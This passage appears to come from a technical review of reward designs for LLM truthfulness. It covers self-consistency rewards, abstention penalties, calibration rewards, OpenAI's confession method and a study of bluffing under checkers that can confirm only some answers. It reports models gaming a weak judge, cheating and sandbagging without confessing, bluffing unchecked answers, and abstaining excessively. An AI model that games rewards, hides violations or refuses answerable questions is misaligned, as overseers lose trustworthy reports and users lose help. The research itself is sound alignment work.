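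Wrong labels alone don't seem to cause the collapse. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced the true answers to some questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and kept these labels fixed throughout training. Replacing up to 30% of the answers made little difference in most settings, and the Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% replaced. Unlike these fixed labels, a majority vote changes with the policy, so the model can alter the label by altering its answers.

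In the same experiment, some Qwen models improved even when almost all their labels were wrong. An improvement in a Qwen model is therefore poor evidence that majority voting gave it useful information about which answers were right.

### Using the reasoning as well as the answer

Zhang, Yao and colleagues designed CoVo to reward steady reasoning instead of popular answers. After each step in a chain of reasoning, CoVo measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer its samples reached. Two numbers summarise the chain. Consistency is the share of steps at which the chain's own final answer is the most probable. Volatility is how far into the chain a different answer was last the most probable. CoVo combines these numbers across all samples that reach the same answer and adds a bonus for exploring less predictable steps.

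Unlike a majority vote, this can favor a minority answer. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, average consistency was 0.82 for correct chains and 0.24 for incorrect ones. If those averages held in the shared-error case, the four right samples would receive a higher reward than the six wrong ones. However, a model that leans towards a misconception from the start may also reason steadily towards it, and CoVo would then reward the misconception. The volatility term gives limited protection because, in the version behind the main results, it lowers the reward only when volatility differs among samples with the same answer, so it does not penalize a group of equally unsteady chains.

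The measured improvement over TTRL was very small. The scores below are for MATH-500, where one question is worth 0.2 percentage points.

| Model | TTRL | CoVo | GRPO with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.0% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.8% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 78.4% | 78.2% |

CoVo's advantage is one or two questions out of 500. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also report that CoVo's reward picked out correct answers more reliably during training than a majority vote did. That may matter more in long runs, but they went through the training questions only once.

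### Taking the vote from somewhere else

Co-rewarding still uses a majority vote, but takes it from different samples than the ones being graded. In one version, another model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question. The majority answer to the rephrased question is then the label for grading answers to the original, and the majority answer to the original is the label for grading answers to the rephrased question. A second version takes the vote from a "teacher", a copy of the model that is updated slowly towards the policy. At each step, the teacher's new weights are an average of its previous weights and the policy's, with its previous weights counting for at least 99%, rising to 99.99% by the end of training. A third version uses the teacher to vote on the rephrased questions.

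Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested these rewards on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 mathematics questions on which ordinary majority voting collapsed.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 26.2% | 39.2% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 64.1% | 42.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 78.4% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Slow teacher | 80.6% | 91.9% | 49.8% |
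| Both | 81.6% | 90.5% | 48.6% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 85.1% | 49.4% |

GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, so the low starting score probably reflects trouble with the expected answer format as well as with arithmetic. Learning the format may account for some of the large gain on GSM8K and some of the apparent advantage over training with true answers.

Rephrasing a question tests whether the answer stays the same when the wording changes, which a vote on one version can't do. This can expose an error that the wording caused, but not a misconception about the subject. Training with rephrased questions stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Some of its benefit comes from having more questions. After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B scored 79.8% on MATH-500 with ordinary voting and 81.2% with the exchanged votes. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained it on both wordings without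 exchanging the votes, it scored 80.2%.

Because the teacher lags behind the policy, a sudden change in the policy's answers has little immediate effect on the label, so the model can't earn a high reward just by making its current samples agree. This version remained stable on both sets of questions. The teacher also has to improve along with the policy. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues froze it at the original model, the MATH-500 score after training on DAPO-14k fell from 80.6% to 78.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 49.8% to 45.0% for Llama. But the teacher learns from the policy and has no outside evidence, so an error that persists long enough can enter its votes too.

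### Slowing a majority before it becomes fixed

Yang, Xia and colleagues add a guard against early agreement. Their method, DistriTTRL, counts the distinct answers among the samples for each question. If the count is no more than a tenth of the number of samples, it shrinks the update for that question.

With 32 samples, the limit is three distinct answers. The shared-error case has two, so its updates shrink. The scattered-errors case has four and trains at full strength. The guard works as intended in both cases, but it also shrinks the updates for an easy question on which 31 samples are right and one is wrong, because that question has two distinct answers as well. The guard adds a measure of how varied the answers are, which is often informative about the risk of a fixed majority but is not direct evidence of truth.

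DistriTTRL also uses the model's confidence to choose which samples count in the vote, and compares that confidence with records from earlier in training. Its best version raised Qwen2.5-7B's average across the three tests from 51.6% with TTRL to 53.8%, still far below the 78.7% from training on the true answers.

Rahman and colleagues changed the model's preparation instead of its reward. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with worked reasoning that led to correct answers. Training on the majority vote then improved the model, but it did not when the first stage used the same problems with only the final solutions. An extra 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains larger, but only in combination with the worked reasoning. The worked examples had already been checked against known answers, a check the majority vote lacks, so this approach is less useful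 in subjects where no such examples exist.

### Agreement about facts

Errors are less likely to cancel out on factual questions. A model can work out a calculation in several ways, but it usually has to recall a person's birth year directly. Agreement among its answers then measures how strongly the model associates that person with a year.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made early use of this signal in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They split long answers into claims, turned each claim into a question, and sampled the model's answers to that question. They then ranked the long answers by how much the samples agreed on their claims, and used these rankings to build pairs for DPO. They also built pairs by checking claims against documents, as FActScore does. Training on the document-checked pairs gave an error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's for biographies and 40%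 lower for medical questions. Training on the agreement pairs also reduced errors, though by less. Because DPO's pairs are fixed, the model can't change the rankings by changing its answers during training, which protects against the kind of collapse seen in TTRL.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its reward on what the model knew before reinforcement learning. The reward favors answers that cover a checklist of facts the original model knew, which discourages the model from keeping its precision high by saying very little. It also favors answers that avoid claims the original model's knowledge doesn't support, as judged by a self-assessment module trained on that knowledge. The reward needs no search during training, and the paper reports better factuality on several benchmarks of long answers.

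Rewarding agreement can make a model more accurate without teaching it anything new, by making it more reliable at stating information it already has. If a model gives the right birth year in 40% of samples and each of three wrong years in 20%, training it towards its most common answer could raise its accuracy on that question from 40% to nearly 100%.

If many of a model's answers share an error, rewarding agreement would entrench it. A misconception that appears in 60% of samples scores higher than a true claim that appears in 40%. If the model's answers about a date scatter over dozens of years, it has no reliable answer, and the most training can do is teach it to omit the claim or express uncertainty.

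Rewarding agreement can probably improve accuracy less on facts than on mathematics. Learning to solve one equation can help a model solve others, which may be how TTRL exceeds the accuracy of the model's original majority vote. One person's birth year, however, reveals almost nothing about anyone else's, so rewarding consistent factual answers should bring the model close to the accuracy of its original majority vote and then stop helping.

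Precision rises both when a model recalls facts more reliably and when it leaves out facts it doesn't know. Requiring an answer to every question, as in the test of Binary RAR, would distinguish these two causes. On such a test, a consistency reward could raise accuracy on questions where the right answer is already the most common among the model's answers, but on the other questions the model would have nothing to learn the right answer from.

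## Rewarding a model for reporting its own doubt

When a model can't answer a question, the best it can do is say so, but most tests give no credit for that. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, so guessing could only raise a model's score. Asking a model not to guess may not help. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

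### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c, and "I don't know" scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − c(1 − p), which is more than 0 when p is greater than c/(1 + c). When c is 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". When c is 1, answering has the higher expected score only above 50% confidence, and when c is 9, only above 90%. To set a confidence threshold t, a developer chooses c = t/(1 − t).

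A penalty for wrong answers can make admitting ignorance score higher than guessing, even for a model that knows very little. Suppose a model knows the answers to 200 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers everything, it gets about 280 right and 720 wrong. With no penalty, it scores about 280 points, compared with 200 if it admits ignorance on the other 800. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer (c = 1), answering everything scores about −440, while admitting ignorance still scores 200.

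Models can have their own confidence threshold for abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 paper, reports that Gemma 27B, given no instructions about a threshold, tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. This threshold would be optimal under a penalty of about 0.63.

When a detector is used to label answers as wrong, the p in the formula becomes the probability that the answer passes the detector. Suppose c is 1 and the detector's errors are random. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the confidence above which answering increases the expected reward falls only from 50% to 48%. If the true positive rate drops to 60%, this threshold falls to 17%, so the reward encourages many guesses that are probably false.

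### A reward with three values

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set c to 1 in *TruthRL*. They trained small Llama and Qwen models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. When a group of samples contains only abstentions and wrong answers, this reward favors the abstentions, while a reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer provides no signal.

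Other experiments gave abstention a positive or negative reward. If that reward is a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + a)/2. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
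| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With the standard three-valued reward, the model gave 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones than the version that never abstained. The drop in wrong answers doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge, since the rate of wrong answers was between 18.2% and 20.2% across three judge models.

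Wei and colleagues conclude that the best reward for abstaining is 0 and that a positive reward makes the model abstain too often. But they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same reward they used to train the "0" version. A developer who especially needs to avoid errors might prefer the version in the last row. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, another 2026 paper, uses the abstention reward to control this trade-off and reports the best results from moderate values.

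Abstention lost more right answers when the model had no documents to consult. Across four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%, and it abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions. *KARL* (2026) criticizes such methods for refusing too often and losing accuracy. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a 50% threshold is supposed to remove, but the totals don't show how many of the lost answers the model knew. Binary RAR gives the same reward for "I don't know" as for a correct answer, so the model has even less reason to attempt a difficult question.

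### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed penalty trains the model for a single level of risk. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question instead, so one model can suit users who need different levels of reliability. An earlier attempt to train this behavior, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold.

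*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group of two abstentions and two wrong answers, each wrong answer gets −1 at a target of 50% and −9 at a target of 90%. After the division, the advantages are +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering at both targets, so the larger penalty has no extra effect. Some of the difference remains only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. TruthRL also divides by the standard deviation, so the thresholds in the table above are nominal.

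Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group's average but skips the division. The advantages in the example become ±0.5 at the lower target and ±4.5 at the higher one. Questions with high targets can then dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. At the end, a right answer receives 1 − t and a wrong one receives −t. The average reward for answering is therefore p − t, which is still positive only when p is greater than t. Keeping b at 0 throughout made the abstention rate swing sharply, while keeping it at 1 left the model almost insensitive to the target.

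The resulting 4-billion-parameter model followed the target, though not exactly. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of the target. The training did little harm to the model's ability to answer. When He and colleagues set the target to 0, the model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to be correct.

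### Stating a probability

Abstention reveals only whether confidence is above or below a threshold. A model can report more by giving a probability with each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward for this called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

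r = y − (q − y)²

The squared error is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p. The other term, p², increases with p, so the model also gets more reward for choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 when the model states 30% confidence and −0.27 when it states 90%.

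Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward is only the Brier score, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration was perfect.

Some proper scoring rules cause the same problem even when the reward for correctness is present. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors without limit, and with it a sincere answer earns more than a deliberately wrong one given with zero confidence only if p is above about 65%. In a toy task of predicting the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time. A model trained with the Brier score made real predictions and got 34.4% right. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not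 give invalid answers in this way and was only slightly less accurate than RLCR.

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

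| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Average of six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA (one of the six) | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA (one of the six) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. The improvement in calibration came mostly from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with an abstention reward and then asked for probabilities had an error of 0.31, which fits the idea that abstention teaches a single threshold.

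### Unfamiliar subjects

SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts and come without documents. RLCR more than halved the calibration error there, to 0.34, but that is still very large for a model that gets only 12.1% of the questions right. Part of the reason may be that the model was trained on HotpotQA, where it can learn to notice that a paragraph is missing, while SimpleQA requires it to recognize a gap in its own memory.

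RLEC had the same weakness. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell short of the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%. For their 30-billion-parameter model, the shortfall was 0.1 percentage points when they pooled the questions from all eight benchmarks, but 36.8 points on SimpleQA alone, almost the same as the 37.2 points for a model not trained to abstain. The RLEC model abstained more on SimpleQA, but most of the answers it still gave were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions usually come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model little basis for telling which questions it can answer.

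A low calibration error on a new subject can also be a coincidence. The model trained only for correctness stated 85–100% confidence on nearly everything. It was right about 90% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so its calibration error there was only 0.09. Testing it on that dataset alone would not have revealed its overconfidence.

Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain too often. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with a supervised method that taught the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, which neither model was trained on, the supervised model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right. The TruthRL model abstained 2.7% of the time and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

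Stated probabilities are also a coarse signal. The RLCR model in a study by He and colleagues used only multiples of 0.1. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated values stay clustered throughout training, so the model rarely tries other values and the reward can seldom reinforce them. Supervised training on a balanced range of confidence values, before training with the reward, improved calibration for five methods. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that a model may also state different confidences when it gives the same answer twice. The paper's alternative method rewards agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones, using known answers to tell which are right.

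### Doubt inside a long answer

A single probability is of limited use for a biography with 40 claims, and abstaining from the whole biography discards everything the model knows about the person. In the calibration-aware generation method of Luo and colleagues, the model reasons as usual but labels each step reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer on the reliable steps.

The training examples began as reasoning sampled from the model. VeriScore was used to find the share of supported claims in each step, and these shares were turned into labels. GPT-5 then rewrote each final answer to remove or soften anything that came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learned to imitate these examples, and smaller models were then trained further to match a stronger model's word-by-word predictions. None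 of this training used a reward, so the model had no opportunity to find, by trial and error, answers that VeriScore wrongly passed.

Training Qwen3-8B to omit claims selectively raised its average F1 score across five benchmarks from 65.6% to 70.6%, while training it to abstain reduced the score to 30.2%. F1 here combines precision with the number of supported claims, so these results show that selective omission preserves much more useful content than refusal does. They are weaker evidence of truthfulness, because VeriScore both labelled the training data and graded the answers. A model that had learned from the labels which errors VeriScore misses would also score well.

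### Confessions

A model may also have doubts about its conduct, such as whether it followed its instructions or took a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model reports these doubts separately, after its answer. In the report, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model rewards the report only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model doesn't lose any of that reward by admitting a violation.

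In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI explain why this should help. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a cheat has a 50% chance, so training will favor the cheat. Even if the model could also deceive the confession judge half the time, an honest admission would earn more if the judge accepted it more than half the time, which is plausible because the model can show exactly what it did. Checking one admitted fault is also easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

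This argument depends on rewarding the answer separately from the model's report about it. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of honest admissions. A model that cheats and admits it then earns an average of 0.5 for the answer and 0.9 for the report, or 1.4 in total, while one that cheats and denies it earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. If an admission cancelled the reward for the answer, admitting would earn only 0.9, less than the 1.0 for denying.

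OpenAI tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If this is a share of all cases, as the wording suggests, the model failed to report a larger share of its violations. For example, if it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to report 22% of its violations.

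Another experiment deliberately used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge counted badly. During training, the model learned to pass the judge without meeting the word counts, so the judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger evaluator's scores fell. The confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every violation. This is good evidence that a detector too weak to reward answers safely can sometimes still reward admissions safely, at least for faults as easy to demonstrate as a wrong word count.

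Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made the model more likely to admit outright that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, and changed little when it hadn't. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, where confessions appeared to get worse. In most of these failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a consequence described in the test.

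The main difficulty for the argument is faults that are hard to prove. If the judge accepts a false denial 95% of the time and an honest admission only 80% of the time, perhaps because the misconduct is subtle, denial earns more reward. Training would then favor a model that reports what it predicts the judge will believe, like the "human simulator" in the diamond example. Barak and colleagues expect serious and deliberate misconduct to be the easiest to prove, but the experiments so far have been small and don't settle whether that holds for more capable models.

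Confessions are also much less useful against honest mistakes. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations occurred when the model was confused or had not noticed its error. If the model represents a hallucination as true, it has nothing to confess. One practical advantage of confessions over the other methods here is that the judge needs no answer key, so developers can train them on any task.

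The two rewards are separate, but they change the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that training a model to confess could therefore affect how it does the original task. The paper instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer.

Models can also admit to bad habits they don't have. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about habits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions, depending on the habit, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

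## Rewards from checkers that can confirm only some answers

A judge can check a model's admission of a fault more easily than its claim that there was no fault, and many automatic checkers have a similar limitation. For example, tests can prove that a program has a bug, but passing them doesn't prove that it has none. Suppose a developer trains a model to review code. If the model answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, the developer can confirm the answer by running the program. If the model answers "correct", the developer can only run the available tests and reward the answer when the program passes them all. When the program has a bug that the tests miss, the false answer "correct" therefore always earns the reward, while "buggy" earns it only if the model finds an input that exposes the bug.

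### Checked and unchecked answers

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when this kind of reward teaches a model to bluff, which means giving the unchecked answer when it is false. Their code task used short Python functions from MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. Half were correct, and each of the others had one small change that made it fail a hidden test. The model earned b for answering "correct" about any program, r for answering "buggy" with a counterexample that worked, and 0 for answering "buggy" without one. The reward never used the hidden tests, so every buggy program represented one whose bug the tests miss. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, on examples of the task, then trained them with this reward.

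Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on a logic task, for which they could generate unlimited problems. The model receives facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, and decides whether a goal follows from them. It can support the answer "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a complete list of what does follow. A program can check both, so they deliberately created the asymmetry. "Derivable" earned 1 with a valid proof and b = 0.6 without one, while "underivable" earned r with a valid list and 0 otherwise. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B on problems whose proofs were two or three levels deep.

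Honesty here is the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy, or the share of underivable goals that it called underivable. A run counted as surviving if it ended at least 60% honest and as collapsed if it ended at most 20% honest.

Some runs replaced the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r for "underivable" at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The expected reward was therefore the same at the start, but the lottery rewarded valid and invalid lists equally often.

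### The condition for honesty to rise

Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a buggy program, the bluff earns b and an attempt at a counterexample earns pr on average, so the attempt pays better when pr/b is greater than 1. The coder model had p = 0.735 before training. If b is 1, r must be above 1/0.735, or about 1.36. (The experiment used b = 0.3, but only the ratio of r to b matters here.)

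GRPO turns this difference in payoff into a change in the model. Bottman and Oblomkov used the version that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of n answers with k bluffs, the expected advantages are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

If r is 1.2, the average reward for an attempt is 0.88. In a group with two bluffs and six attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of about +0.09 and each attempt about −0.03. Training favors bluffing even though nearly three-quarters of the attempts succeed.

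This comparison leaves out the correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer. Training on those programs also makes "correct" more likely, and because the model uses the same weights for every program, the change spreads to buggy ones. The full condition for a training step to raise honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o c)/(W_t b)

The symbols have these meanings:

- h is the probability that the model calls a particular program buggy. The product h(1 − h) is largest, at 1/4, when the model is evenly split, and is close to 0 when the model almost always gives the same answer.
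- W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs, and W_o is the same sum over the correct ones.
- p̃ is the success rate of counterexamples, averaged over buggy programs with h(1 − h) as the weight.
- c is the average amount by which "buggy" earns less than "correct" on a correct program. In the code task, c equals b.
- s measures how far an update on a correct program moves the answer on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. It is 0 if the two kinds of program don't affect each other and 1 if the model treats them alike.

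The derivation has three steps. First, a group of n answers about one program pushes the model towards "buggy" by (n − 1)h(1 − h) times the difference in average reward between the two answers. This difference is p_i r − b on a buggy program, where p_i is the success rate on that program, and −c on average on a correct one. Second, a small update on one program changes the log-odds of "buggy" on another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, which measures how closely the two updates point in the same direction. Bottman and Oblomkov replace each inner product with the average for its kind of pair. Third, adding up all the updates gives a change on an unseen buggy program proportional to

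W_t(p̃r − b) − sW_o c

Dividing by W_t b gives the condition. The condition predicts the direction of a single training step, and both p̃ and κ change as training continues. As the model becomes nearly certain about the correct programs, W_o shrinks and κ falls towards 0, so the condition reduces to the simple comparison of payoffs.

For the coder model, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and s was 0.89, so κ was about 0.92. Its p̃ was 0.67. With b at 1, honesty therefore rises from the first step only if r is above about 2.87, more than twice the simple threshold of 1.36.

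### Where the threshold fell

The next table shows, for each setting, the nearest ratios at which all runs with a real checker collapsed or all survived. The ratios use the value of p from before the training run. "Pre-trained with checks" means that the model had first gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid proofs and lists.

| Setting | p | All runs collapsed at pr/b | All runs survived at pr/b |
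|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two levels, pre-trained with checks | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three levels, pre-trained with checks | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic, with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. This supports the simple threshold as a safe minimum, though most entries come from only one or two runs and the gaps for code are wide. The threshold also depends on the version of GRPO. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by the standard deviation would lower the threshold for the two-level logic model to r = b, or pr/b = 0.77, but they did not test this.

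A developer who can check both answers can avoid the problem by rewarding only valid evidence. During the pre-training with checks, b was 0 and the models stayed 90–99.5% honest.

### The race below the threshold

A run that starts slightly below the threshold can still recover if the model gets better at the task fast enough. In the two-level logic task with pr/b at 0.95, honesty in the four checked runs fell to lows of 6–48%, then recovered to 68–85% by step 160. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1% or less.

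Below the threshold, training makes attempts rarer, but it also makes the remaining ones better because the checker rewards only valid attempts. In the four checked runs, the success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.86–0.87, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to 1.06–1.07. Honesty recovers if the ratio passes 1 while the model still makes enough attempts to learn from. The lottery gives no incentive to raise the success rate. By the end of the checked runs, attempts succeeded 12 percentage points more often than before training, and a shift toward easier problems explained only about 1 of those points.

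The range in which a run can recover is narrow. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two checked runs survived, and at 0.80 all the checked runs collapsed. On the three-level task at 0.92, three checked runs fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less. Before those runs finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and none did. Across all nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five checked runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. Since the two rewards started with equal payoffs, this is good evidence that checking the attempts caused the difference.

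### The dip and the ceiling

Just above the threshold, honesty falls before it rises, because κ starts high. On the two-level logic task at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty dropped from 99% to 84–94% and then climbed to 94–98%. The dip was much deeper on code. The table shows the coder model's results, with r rescaled to b = 1.

| pr/b | r | Buggy programs called buggy, step 10 | Buggy programs called buggy, step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 |
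|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 1.29 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 1.70 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 2.72 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 4.08 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

At step 40, the model called none of the buggy programs buggy at either r = 1.29 or r = 1.70. Only the run at r = 1.70 later recovered, and a developer who stopped at step 40 could not have told the two apart. Phi-3.5's rate fell to 7% at r = 1.70 and had recovered only to 49% after 200 steps.

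To test whether the correct programs caused the dip, Bottman and Oblomkov removed them from training and kept r at 1.70. The dip disappeared, and the coder called 92% of buggy programs buggy by step 10. But by step 30 it did not call any correct program correct, because training no longer rewarded it for doing so.

Paying too much for "buggy" has a similar effect. The push towards "buggy" spreads to the correct programs, and it outweighs their own push towards "correct" when

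p̃r/b > 1 + (W_o c)/(s′W_t b)

Here s′ measures how far an update on a buggy program moves the answer on a correct one, compared with an update on another correct program. For the coder, s′ was 1.08, so this ceiling is at about r = 2.94. Honesty rises from the first step only when r is above 2.87, which leaves a narrow range, from 2.87 to about 2.94, that avoids both the initial dip in honesty and the damage to correct programs.

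After training at r of about 4.1, the coder called roughly half of the correct programs buggy, and Phi-3.5 did about the same. A developer who measured only the share of bugs found would have picked this setting, because the coder found 93% of them. But half of the test programs were correct, so the coder's overall accuracy fell from 73% before training to 69%. At r = 2.72, it was about 77%. Each code result comes from a single run, so small differences in accuracy may not be reliable, but both models showed the large drop in accuracy on correct programs.

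### Paying generously, then cutting

A model that has already improved can stay honest at a lower r. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose training with the checker at a ratio above 1, measuring the new success rate p_t, and lowering r once p_t is high enough to keep p_t r/b above 1 at the lower value. By then κ has also fallen, so the model should avoid most of the dip.

On the two-level logic task, the model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0, which was then cut to 0.95, calculated with the original p. The success rate had by then risen to 0.866, so the ratio for the improved model was 1.06. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. On the three-level task, pre-training with checks served as the generous phase and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. At r/b = 1.39, three runs from the improved model ended 78–82% honest, while three from the original model ended 20–47%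 honest.

They did not try the schedule on code. After 100 steps at r = 2.72, 80% of the coder's counterexamples worked, so the rule would let r fall to just above 1/0.8 = 1.25, compared with 1.36 before training. The rule may be stricter than necessary. When the generous phase used the lottery, the model's success rate did not rise and the ratio after the cut was 0.93, but honesty still recovered to 83% after falling to 29%.

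### When "I don't know" is the safe answer

The same analysis applies to the abstention rewards in the previous section, because "I don't know" earns a fixed reward without being checked. Here the model goes wrong by saying it doesn't know when it could answer. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The model got 70.1% of its answers right, so the threshold was λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

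With a penalty a quarter of that size, the model abstained on 1–3% of problems. With a penalty four times that size, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A penalty of 9.4 should make abstaining worthwhile only when the model is less than 90% confident, but training pushed the model towards making the same choice, to answer or to abstain, on nearly every problem.

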